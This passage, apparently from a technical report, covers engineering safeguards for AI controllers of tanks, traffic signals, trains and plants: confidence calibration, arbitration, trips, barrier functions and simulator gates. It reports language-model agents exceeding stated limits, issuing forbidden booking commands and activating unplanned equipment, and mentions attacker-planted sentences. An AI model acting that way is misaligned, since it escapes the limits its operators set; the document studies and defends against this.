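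In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found that such thresholds become unreliable when clutter, lighting or the wording of instructions changes. With one policy on a real robot, adding altered examples to the failure detector's training and calibration raised its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught, from 0.41 to 0.54. But flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. With another policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 from flagging every run.

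In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) instead trained a robot model so that its confidence in its movements would reflect success. The AUROC reached 0.74, while average task success fell from 58% to 55%. Godwin claims that the method detects failures better, but does not claim an established safety benefit.

### How well language models judge their own work

Language models can also state their confidence in words, but recent tests suggest they are often far too confident. Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 difficult coding tasks to agents built on three models. For each attempt, another agent using the same model reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

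| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling, a method similar to temperature scaling, reduced it to 0.01. However, the AUROC of the original estimates was only 0.58, and Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the corrected figures were right on average but barely distinguished good code from bad.

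Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell by similar amounts on successes and failures. A rule that called in a plant operator whenever confidence dropped would have done so on nearly every task.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in longer tasks. The study tested five models on 646 research questions, with up to 80 searches or page visits per attempt. Confidence at the end separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty scored above 0.60. The agents often changed their line of search, so their early confidence referred to plans they later dropped.

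Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the agent finishes and restarting if its final confidence is low. That works for a web search, where a bad answer only wastes time, but an agent controlling a plant may already have moved several valves by the time it finishes.

Combining confidence figures from individual steps doesn't solve this. Lin and colleagues show that even perfectly calibrated figures for the steps can give a badly wrong figure for the whole task. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right and no later step can repair a mistake, multiplying gives a 61% chance that the task succeeds, but this assumes the steps are independent. The actual chance is 99% if mistakes always occur together and 50% if they never do.

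In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests three ways of asking agents for their confidence and similarly concludes that the figures can help rank decisions but aren't probabilities until someone recalibrates them. All these results come from software tasks, and the three models that Kaddour and colleagues used have since been succeeded, so the exact gaps may not carry over. A plant's owner would still be unwise to compare a language model's raw confidence with a threshold of 0.995.

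### How many trials a claim needs

A controller that makes no mistakes in testing may just have been lucky. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a claim that the error rate is below *p* with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p*

| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no errors |
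|---|---|
| Below 5% | About 60 |
| Below 0.5% (the tank's usual threshold) | About 600 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 40,000 (the flood threshold of 0.999975) | About 120,000 |

A single error raises the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. To test a confidence threshold, the trials also have to be decisions that the controller rated at or above that threshold. Testing has to start again after any change to the controller that could affect its errors.

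At one decision a minute, the tank produces 30,000 decisions in three weeks. But they aren't independent, because a calm night gives hundreds of nearly identical decisions. If decisions come in groups of *m* and the correlation within a group is *ρ*, then *n* decisions are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With hourly groups of 60 and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 decisions are worth about 980. Three faultless weeks would then support an error rate below about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. Supporting 1 in 10,000 would take about 21 months.

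Agent tests have the same problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) labels each run a success or failure and compares the confidence at every step with that one label. A thousand runs of 50 steps each therefore provide 1,000 independent outcomes, not 50,000.

### Simulation, proof and physical limits

A simulator can run 30,000 varied trials overnight, but the result applies only to the simulated tank. If that tank's outflow is always 1 m³ per minute, even a million successful runs don't test how the system would handle a closed valve downstream. Simulated and real performance can differ greatly even without an unusual event, as with the Darmstadt heating program, which did much worse in the factory than in simulation.

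Simulation is still a good way to find failures, since one simulated overflow can expose a real flaw. It can also supplement real data. Rajaprakash and colleagues built better failure detectors by training them on varied simulated runs and calibrating them on a real robot than by using real runs alone.

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody tested. Du and Chan find the strongest guarantees where a language model writes control code in advance and engineers verify it before it runs, and the weakest where the model issues actions directly. For a model that adjusts a conventional controller's targets, their stability argument requires a limit on the probability of a large error. That probability has to be measured, so the 3/*p* rule applies again.

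A physical limit can make that measurement unnecessary. If the tank had an overflow pipe at 3.8 m that could safely carry away 3 m³ per minute, the water would stay below 4 m whatever the controller did. The company would have to show that the pipe was large enough and clear of debris, which is much easier than testing a learned model 30,000 times.

A separate trip also reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the company wants no more than 1 in 10,000 episodes of high water to end in an overflow. If the trip fails at most 1 time in 30, the controller can mishandle up to 1 episode in 333. Supporting those two claims takes about 90 faultless tests of the trip and 1,000 faultless episodes for the controller. Each claim has its own 5% chance of error, so a careful assessor would ask for somewhat more. The reduction disappears if the trip and the controller rely on the same level sensor,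 because one stuck reading could then make both fail.

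## Resolving conflicts between commands

All three sensors read 2.5 m, so the level is not in dispute. The AI controller requests an inflow of 2 m³ per minute because it predicts heavy demand this evening. Another program, which schedules pumping for when electricity is cheap, requests 0. An operator ordered 1 m³ per minute an hour ago and is now away at lunch. The valve can take only one position, so something has to choose among the three commands, a process engineers call arbitration.

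If nobody specifies how to resolve conflicting commands, the system usually follows the latest one. With both programs sending a command every minute, the valve would swing between 2 and 0 all day, even though neither program is faulty.

### Ways to choose a command

The simplest method is a fixed priority order. For the tank, the order might be the trip, the operator, the AI controller and then the pumping schedule, with the valve following the highest one that has an active command. The result is easy to predict, but a forgotten command near the top blocks everything below it. If the operator went to lunch without cancelling an order, it would keep overriding the AI controller and the pumping schedule.

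Process plants often use selectors instead. A low selector passes on the lowest of several requests, and a high selector passes on the highest. Suppose an ordinary level controller calculates a cap on the tank's inflow:

cap = 1 + 5 × (2.8 − level)

At 2.5 m the cap is 2.5 m³ per minute, so the AI controller's request for 2 m³ per minute goes through. At 2.7 m the cap is 1.5 m³ per minute, which replaces the request. At 3.0 m the cap is zero. The AI controller keeps working throughout, and control passes smoothly between it and the cap.

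A high selector can add a minimum inflow to stop the tank running dry. If a fault sets the minimum to 1 and the cap to 0, the valve shuts when the low selector comes last but stays open when the high selector does. Overflow is the worse outcome for this tank, so the low selector should come last.

The AI controller also needs to receive the command the valve actually followed. If it uses an inflow of 2 in its prediction when the selector allowed only 1.5, the error in its predicted level grows by 2.5 cm every minute. Conventional controllers that add up their past errors have a similar problem called windup. The total keeps growing while another command is in force, so the controller opens the valve too far when it regains control.

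Another method gives one party exclusive control of the valve for a limited time. Everyone else's commands are refused until the holder gives up control or fails to renew it. Numbering each period of control prevents old commands from causing trouble:

1. The AI controller takes the valve for five minutes and receives the number 41.
2. It sends a command to open the valve, but the network delays the message.
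3. The five minutes pass without a renewal, so its control lapses.
4. The operator takes the valve, receives the number 42 and shuts it.
5. The delayed command arrives, marked 41. The valve's computer has already accepted number 42, so it discards the command.

Without the numbers, the valve would reopen after the operator had shut it. A command can also carry an expiry time and conditions, such as "open to 2 m³ per minute before 10:05, if the level is still below 2.8 m". The expiry time works only if the clocks at both ends agree.

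Joint optimisation gives all the requests to one program, which looks for the best combination. Suppose three identical tanks share a pipe that can deliver 4 m³ per minute, and each requests 2. A fixed priority order would give them 2, 2 and 0, and the last tank would fall by 5 cm per minute. A joint optimiser could instead choose inflows *x*ᵢ as close as possible to the requests *r*ᵢ by minimising

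*w*₁(*r*₁ − *x*₁)² + *w*₂(*r*₂ − *x*₂)² + *w*₃(*r*₃ − *x*₃)², with *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ 4

With equal weights *w*, each tank gets 1.33 and all three levels rise. If one tank supplies a hospital and has four times the weight, it gets 1.78 and the others get 1.11 each.

The optimiser needs accurate information about every tank, and its failure affects all of them. Sometimes the constraints cannot all be met, for example if each tank must receive at least 1 and the pipe delivers only 2.4. Engineers have to decide in advance which constraint to relax in such cases, so they still need a priority order.

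### An ambulance, a bus and a queue of cars

Traffic signals face these conflicts every day. Suppose the main road at a junction has a green light, and giving green to anyone else takes 17 seconds: 12 for pedestrians to finish crossing, 3 of yellow and 2 with every light red. Three requests arrive together:

- A congestion optimiser requests 30 more seconds of green for a long queue on the main road.
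- A bus with 40 passengers will arrive on the side street in 15 seconds.
- An ambulance carrying three people will reach the main road's left-turn lane in 25 seconds. Four cars are waiting there, and they need 8 seconds of green arrow to get out of its way.

If the ambulance has priority, the signal starts changing at once. The arrow turns green after 17 seconds, the four cars leave by 25 seconds, and the ambulance drives through without stopping. It clears the junction by 30 seconds. After 5 seconds of yellow and red, the bus gets a green light at 35 seconds, having waited 20 seconds.

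If the bus goes first, it gets a green at 17 seconds and keeps it for at least 7 seconds. The arrow then turns green at 29 seconds, and the cars have left by 37, so the ambulance waits 12 seconds.

| Who goes first | Bus waits | Ambulance waits | Total wait, counting each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 20 s | 0 s | 800 person-seconds |
| Bus | 2 s | 12 s | 116 person-seconds |

An optimiser that counted everyone's time equally would therefore delay the ambulance. To put the ambulance first, it would have to weight a second of ambulance time more than 20 times as heavily as a second of bus time, and the weight would have to be higher for a fuller bus. It is safer to rank the ambulance above the others and let the optimiser share out the remaining time.

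Even the ambulance's request shouldn't shorten the yellow light or the time with every light red, and a separate monitor should block conflicting greens regardless of the arbitration result. The request also needs an expiry time, or an ambulance that turned off before the junction could leave the side street at a red light indefinitely. If two ambulances approach on crossing roads, the ranking doesn't determine which goes first, so the city needs a tie-break, such as giving green to the one that will arrive first.

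### How two sensible controllers can oscillate

Selectors and priority orders resolve conflicts between commands sent to the same actuator. Controllers with separate actuators can also interfere with each other through the process they share.

Suppose the tank has two inlets, each with its own controller, and both controllers have a target level of 2.5 m. Every four minutes, each controller reads the level and sets its inflow to correct the whole error by the next reading. If the level is 10 cm low, the tank is 2 m³ short, so each controller adds 0.5 m³ per minute. Together they add twice what the tank needs, so four minutes later the level is 10 cm too high. Both then cut their inflows to correct the new error. Together they again overcorrect, and the level drops to 10 cm too low, completing a cycle that repeats every eight minutes.

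If each controller corrects a share *k* of the error, then

- with one controller, the next error = (1 − *k*) × the present error
- with two controllers, the next error = (1 − 2*k*) × the present error

With *k* = 1.2, a single controller overshoots slightly, but each correction shrinks the error to a fifth of its size. With two controllers, each round of corrections increases the error by 40% until the valves reach their limits, a problem that testing either controller alone would not reveal.

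Halving both corrections would fix this, but only if someone knows both controllers are there. A more robust fix is to make one controller responsible for the level and let the other make only slow changes to the first one's target. The language-model supervisors that Du and Chan describe use this separation of speeds.

### School buses and remote advice

Two rules in the same controller can also conflict. Waymo programmed its cars to stay stopped for a school bus that is picking up children and to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In autumn 2025, some cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be impeding it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

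The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Both rules were reasonable, and the rule about priority vehicles had existed earlier without causing this behaviour. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November, it had changed the software so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped.

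A car passed another bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, but this time a person was involved. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. A school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
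2. The car sent a question to remote assistance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. An agent in Michigan answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB report is preliminary, and by September 2026 the agency had not published a probable cause, so it is still unclear why the agent gave the wrong answer.

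Self-driving companies had offered assurances about this kind of mistake. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers an automated vehicle's questions without driving it. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Zoox went further in its letter, claiming that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the remote worker's pictures were out of date. May Mobility described controls that block expired commands in its letter. Waymo likewise says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its system can use or reject the advice.

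According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the Austin case "casts doubt" on these assurances. That is fair, but a car may be better able to reject a suggested path than a factual answer. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. Waymo's letter cites a video of a car delaying a suggested route for that reason. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact. If a car needs an agent to tell it whether a bus has its signals on, it may have little evidence of its own for rejecting the answer. A collision check would not necessarily have stopped the car either, because a road can be clear until a child steps out.

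The car could still treat the answer as evidence rather than a decision. Suppose its sensors gave a 60% chance that the signals were active, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the odds become 1.5 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.03, which leaves a 3% chance that the signals are active. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when that chance is below 1%. On these invented figures, it should stay put and look again.

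School-bus incidents continued, including one in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the software fix was complete, although the company says it has received no citations since March. The regulator has not yet determined the causes. Reordering two rules in the software would not, by itself, stop a car from acting on a person's wrong answer.

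### Whether a human command should always win

There are good reasons to rank people above machines. An operator may know something that no sensor measures, such as that a mechanic is working inside the tank's inlet pipe, and a person has to be answerable for the result. The 737 MAX crashes also show that giving software the last word everywhere would be reckless.

A mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows the danger of always following the human. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend.

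Seven seconds later, the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told the same crew to climb. The TCAS units on the two aircraft had coordinated their instructions, so the cargo jet's unit told its crew to descend. The cargo crew obeyed. The Russian crew kept following the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his order. Both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people on board died.

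The controller's order might have separated the aircraft if the cargo jet had stayed level, and the TCAS instructions might have done so if both crews had obeyed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller orders the opposite.

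There are strong reasons to give TCAS priority over the air traffic controller. It does one narrow job in the last seconds before a collision, it measures the other aircraft's position directly, and it coordinates its instruction with the one given to the other aircraft. The controller's information was older, and he could not see the instructions TCAS had given the crews. Reacting quickly is not enough reason to give the same priority to an AI controller that optimises traffic or water flow.

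The Austin agent and the Zurich controller were both human and both wrong, but their errors don't justify a blanket rule in favour of machines, because the action a command calls for matters at least as much as who gives it. In Austin, the car had already stopped correctly and moving it required a reason, whereas the crew over Überlingen had to do something within seconds.

Companies can also limit what a human command may do. Tesla's letter to Markey says that remote staff can take direct control of a robotaxi only as a last resort, when it is travelling at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it no faster than 10 mph. These limits reduce the damage a mistaken or unauthorised command can do, although a car at 10 mph can still injure someone.

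### Stopping and starting

A common rule lets any party stop an action but requires agreement to start one. For the tank, it might look like this:

| Kind of command | Who may give it | How the rule can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the inflow or shut the inlet | The operator, the AI controller or the trip, alone | The tank runs dry |
| Raise the inflow above 2 m³ per minute | The AI controller and the operator together | Firefighters need water and the operator is away |
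| Cancel a stop | The person who ordered it, or someone who has checked the reason | Both have gone home |

The last row is easy to forget, but an operator's stop would be worthless if the AI controller could cancel it by requesting more water a minute later. The rule would also have helped in Austin if the car had needed both the agent's answer and its own clear view of retracted stop arms before moving.

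Unnecessary stops become more common when any one of several people or programs can stop a system. If ten people and programs can each stop a water tank's inflow, and each does so by mistake on 1% of days, the inflow stops needlessly on about one day in ten. An attacker also needs to take over only one of them to cut off the water.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. Shutting off a tunnel's fans during a fire can trap people in smoke. Waymo's letter describes a tool for cars stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can use it to prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

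Defining the safe direction for each state of the equipment is therefore better than assuming it is always "stop". When the tank level is above 2.8 m, any party may reduce the inflow. Below 0.6 m, any party may raise the inflow to 1.5 m³ per minute, but cutting it further requires agreement. If the low reading is false, the level rises by only 2.5 cm per minute, and the separate trip can still shut the inlet at 3.70 m.

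Stop commands also need different expiry rules depending on their purpose. An ordinary order to shut the inlet could lapse after twenty minutes unless the operator renews it, because a tank at 2 m runs dry in forty minutes. But a mechanic inside the inlet pipe could drown if the order lapsed, so the valve should be padlocked shut and the mechanic should hold the only key.

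## Enforcing limits independently of the AI

The padlock on the tank's inlet keeps the valve shut whatever command arrives. An instruction to leave the valve alone would protect the mechanic only while the AI controller followed it. The water company can likewise write any other limit into the controller's instructions, build it into the reward used in training, or enforce it with separate equipment that the controller can't change.

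### Limits inside the AI

A language model told never to request more than 2 m³ per minute will usually comply, but nothing in the model guarantees it. A confusing alarm log or a sentence planted by an attacker can make it exceed the limit.

Such failures can go unnoticed, as a test with airline bookings shows. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) gave agents the airline's rules in writing, but the booking software carried out any correctly formatted command, even forbidden ones. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, 78% of failures left a wrong booking record without any error message. The researchers then added four short programs that checked each command against the booking database before it ran. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the programs still blocked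 at least one command in 43 of 250 attempts.

Some of those blocks were probably mistakes. In the tests with the smaller model, about 19 in 20 of the blocks made by one of the four programs were wrong (5% precision). Nearly all the improvement came from another program, whose 161 blocks were all correct.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a simulated process plant. They told language models which pumps and valves each recovery plan required. When a pump was failing, GPT-4o-mini always switched on everything the plan needed, but 71 of its 184 activations were of equipment outside the plan. GPT-4.1-mini made no such errors, so a better model helps, but a plant's owner would still have to test whether the next update behaves as well.

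A limit in the reward has a different weakness, which is that training can trade it off against other goals. Suppose a policy earns one point for each pound saved on electricity and loses 10,000 points for an overflow. Filling the tank higher at night saves £20 but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of overflow. The expected penalty is 10 points, less than the 20 points gained, so training favours the riskier plan. A penalty of a million points would reverse that result, but only for the kinds of overflow that the simulator can produce.

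### Trips, conflict monitors and train protection

Engineers built protection layers long before AI controllers existed. In process plants, the usual one is a trip with its own parts. The tank's trip needs its own level switch, its own simple logic and a second inlet valve upstream of the one the AI controller moves. When the switch detects a level of 3.70 m, the second valve closes and stays closed until a person resets the trip. The AI controller is not connected to any of these parts.

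Traffic-signal cabinets in North America contain a conflict monitor. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps and compares the result with a list, set in hardware, of lights that may be green together. If conflicting greens last for about half a second, the monitor overrides the signal controller and sets the lights flashing. Because it checks the voltage on the lamp wires rather than the controller's commands, it can also catch a wiring fault. It would work the same way if a language model chose the signal phases.

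On some railways, including the Thameslink route through central London, one system drives the train and another supervises it. The automatic driver accelerates and brakes to keep to the timetable. The European Train Control System (ETCS) calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, and it applies the brakes if the train goes faster. Leaving out the margins for reaction time, gradient and wet rails, that speed is

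*v* = √(2 × *a* × *d*)

where *a* is the braking the train can rely on and *d* is the distance to the stopping point. With braking of 0.7 m/s², the limit is about 135 km/h at 1,000 m and 67 km/h at 250 m. Today's automatic train drivers are mostly conventional software, but ETCS could supervise a learned one with the same formula.

All three devices are much simpler than the systems they supervise, which makes them easier to test. None of them has to judge whether a command was given for a good reason. But they respond bluntly. A tripped tank receives no water and a flashing junction carries far less traffic, so engineers want the devices to act rarely.

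### Switching to a trusted backup

Runtime assurance keeps the process going by handing control to a simpler controller. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, sets out a similar arrangement for aircraft with software too complex to verify by the usual methods. For the tank, the parts would be:

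- an untrusted controller, which is the AI controller
- a trusted backup, such as an ordinary level controller that brings the water back to 2 m
- a monitor, which checks whether the backup could still prevent an overflow
- a switch, which connects one of the two controllers to the valve

The difficult part is the switching condition. The monitor has to act before the level reaches a point from which the backup can't recover, so it must allow for everything that could happen before the backup takes effect:

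reading + sensor error + rise before the next check + rise while the valve responds < 4 m

At full inflow, with one check a minute and two minutes for the valve to respond, the reading must stay below 4.00 − 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 3.60 m. To avoid setting off the trip as well, the company must start from 3.70 m and allow for errors in both the monitor's sensor and the trip's, so the switch has to happen by 3.70 − 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 3.20 m.

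The switch also needs a rule for returning control. If the AI controller regained control of the valve as soon as the reading fell below 3.20 m, control could pass back and forth every minute. Waiting until the reading falls below 2.8 m avoids this.

The safety argument relies on the monitor, switch and backup, so the company can update the AI controller without redoing the argument. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) points out that verifying one particular controller doesn't have this advantage. It proposes a filter for software agents, built from records of past actions, that caps the probability of irreversible harm during a task of limited length. The guarantee is meant to cover every controller that respects the filter. The tests built a filter from one scripted agent's records, then applied it to that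 agent and three language models.

### Deriving a barrier for the tank

A safety filter can also correct a command without replacing the controller. One common method uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter limits how fast that quantity may shrink. For the tank:

1. Choose the gap below the rim, 4 − level, as the barrier function.
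2. Choose an approach rate of 0.1 per minute. The gap may then shrink each minute by at most a tenth of its present size.
3. Work out how fast a command shrinks the gap. With the usual outflow, this is (inflow − 1) / 20 metres per minute.
4. Require (inflow − 1) / 20 ≤ 0.1 × (4 − level), which rearranges to

inflow ≤ 1 + 20 × 0.1 × (4 − level)

At 3.0 m, the filter allows the full 3 m³ per minute. At 3.5 m, it cuts a request for 3 m³ per minute to 2, while a request for 1.5 passes unchanged. At 4 m, it would allow only 1 m³ per minute, just enough to replace the outflow. The operator controls the valve from 3.0 m upward, so in this range the filter mostly checks the operator's commands. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which proposes such filters for agents that control machines, describes the correction as minimal, meaning that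 the filter picks the command closest to the request that satisfies the limit.

In theory, the water approaches 4 m without reaching it. From 3.5 m, the gap halves about every seven minutes. But the water would reach 3.70 m, where the trip fires, after only five minutes, so engineers would put a lower level in the formula. Using 3.4 m instead of 4 m leaves enough room for errors in both the filter's sensor and the trip's.

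The result is only as accurate as the level estimate. With the earlier readings of 3.5, 3.6 and 2.1 m, the median gives the correct limit of 2 m³ per minute. The mean, 3.067 m, would give a limit of 2.87 m³ per minute. Even with correct arithmetic, the filter would then approve nearly full inflow into a tank that is only half a metre from overflowing.

The approach rate also has to suit the valve's response time. At 0.5 per minute, the filter leaves the valve fully open until the water reaches 3.8 m. If the valve takes two minutes to respond, the tank overflows before the correction takes effect. At 0.02 per minute, the filter would start cutting the AI controller's usual maximum of 2 m³ per minute at only 1.5 m, which would leave much of the tank unused. At 0.1 per minute, it starts to restrict full inflow at 3.0 m, which leaves time for a slow valve to respond.

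### Shields and predictive filters

Barrier functions suit commands that vary smoothly. A shield suits a controller that picks from a list, such as a set of signal phases. Engineers build one by working backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state, here any level of 4 m or more.
2. Remove each action that could lead to a marked state.
3. Mark any state that has no actions left, and repeat until nothing changes.

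Suppose the tank's controller chooses an inflow of 0, 1, 2 or 3 m³ per minute and keeps it for two minutes. The shield's limits differ from the barrier's, even if both ignore sensor error and the valve's response time:

| Level | Highest inflow under the shield (m³ per minute) | Highest inflow under the barrier (m³ per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 3 | 2.0 |
| 3.7 m | 3 | 1.6 |
| 3.8 m | 2 | 1.4 |
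| 3.9 m | 1 | 1.2 |

The shield allows any action after which the system can still be kept safe, then tightens sharply near the rim. This gives the AI controller more freedom than the barrier, which acts earlier and changes the flow more gently, but it also makes a small error in the model matter more. A shield's list also grows quickly with the number of measurements. Ten variables divided into 20 ranges each produce about 10 trillion combinations.

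A predictive safety filter checks each command as it arrives, so the whole list doesn't have to be made in advance. It simulates the command followed by a safe stop. If the simulated stop succeeds, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, it looks for the closest command that would still allow a safe stop.

For the tank, the simulation might apply the requested inflow for one minute and then allow two minutes for the valve to close. A request for 3 m³ per minute raises the water level by at most 30 cm in that time. The request passes if the level starts at 3.5 m but fails at 3.75 m, where the filter would cut it to just under 2.67 m³ per minute. A predictive filter can also use information about the future, such as a planned closure of the outlet. It needs more computing during operation than the other two methods, and someone has to decide what happens if the calculation doesn't finish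 in time.

### Language models checked by simulators

A distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, has too many interacting parts for a one-line formula. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, therefore used a simulator as the check. Every five minutes, a language model proposes purity targets for the products at the top and bottom of the column. The software then does the following:

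1. It copies the present state of the plant into a simulator.
2. It runs the proposal 30 minutes ahead, with the ordinary controllers working as usual.
3. It tests the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators.
4. If a limit fails, it keeps the last accepted targets and records which limit failed and by how much.

If the simulation itself fails, the software blocks the proposal. In the first tests, it blocked none of 120 proposals at the column's normal operating point, 23 of 120 at a second point and 25 of 120 at a third. At the second point, the worst run's accumulated error fell from 11.5 to 0.8.

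The gate didn't make the language model a good controller for every task. Without the gate, the model was better than a conventional controller at reaching new targets away from the normal operating point, but its error was about ten times as large when resisting disturbances. The model drifted away from the required purity in 6 of 10 runs. The gate only limited how far it drifted, whereas adding one line to the prompt reduced the number of runs with drift to zero. Instructions can thus reduce the number of bad proposals, while the gate limits the damage from those that remain.

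Rosenthal's plant was a simulation, so the gate could test each proposal on an exact copy of it, which no real plant has. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, deliberately used an inaccurate simulator for this check. Their language model adjusts a controller for a machine that winds thin film between rollers. After every change, the controller has to keep the motor commands within limits, perform better and stay stable when the simulator's parameters vary. Those parameters differed by 8% to 50% from those of the "real" machine, which was a second simulation. Two rounds of changes still reduced the tension error from 2.4 to 1.0 newtons. The abstract mentions a lab-scale system, but the conclusion lists hardware tests as future work.

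Vyas and colleagues tested whether language models could recover a simulated chemical reactor from faults. Their software simulates each action a model proposes and checks the result against fixed rules before anything reaches the plant. If no proposal passes in time, a safety system takes over. GPT-4.1-mini produced an accepted recovery in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. With the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs, and repeated feedback from the checks never turned a failed attempt into a success. Runs took 40 to 50 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a slow reactor but far too long for a car's brakes.

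On a real power grid, the limits would also have to be checked before the AI acts. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that repairs faults on a power network. It changes a generator setting or disconnects a line, then recalculates the flows and looks for voltages more than 5% from normal or lines above their rated load. Checking afterwards is fine in a simulated network, because software can restore an earlier copy.

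Tests on real equipment are much rarer and smaller. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on two laboratory heaters with a power limit of 0.3 watts and a fan cooling one of them. GPT-3.5 controlled the average temperature slightly less accurately than a conventional controller, with a mean error of 1.03 against 0.76. It took 34 seconds on average to answer and once took 73. The temperatures kept changing during that time, so the readings behind each proposal were out of date when it was checked.

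The same experiment shows why a language model shouldn't do the checking. In one example, the forecast was more than 3 °C too high after only 30 seconds, because the model ignored heat losses or simplified the equations too much. The retry rule was also weak, because after a fixed number of attempts the software applied the best command available, even if it had failed the check. That is tolerable for a heater of less than a watt. For larger equipment, Vyas and Mercangöz's general design hands control to a cautious fallback or a person.

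Robotics research provides some evidence from outside process control. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) tested a check on plans generated by a language model, using 230 written commands, 30 simulated scenes and a physical robot. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions, but it was tested only in simulation.

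None of these experiments shows that a language model can safely run a full-sized plant with a simulator checking its actions. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, found a similar gap in computer networks, where the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults but much weaker for agents that change settings.

### How protection layers fail

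A wrong model of the plant is the most basic problem. If the tank's outflow stops, the barrier still allows an inflow of 1 m³ per minute at the rim, and the tank overflows. Using the outlet's flow meter in the formula fixes this particular error:

inflow ≤ measured outflow + 20 × 0.1 × (4 − level)

At 3.5 m with no outflow, the limit falls from 2 to 1 m³ per minute. Other errors are harder to fix. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can check a recovery only for kinds of fault that engineers have already described, and Xia likewise lists dependence on precise digital models as a limitation. The check is least reliable for unfamiliar faults, when an operator might most want a language model's suggestions.

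Common-cause failures affect protection layers as well as sensors. If the barrier, the backup and the trip all read the same level sensor, one stuck float defeats all three. A separate sensor therefore adds more protection than a second filter that uses the same reading.

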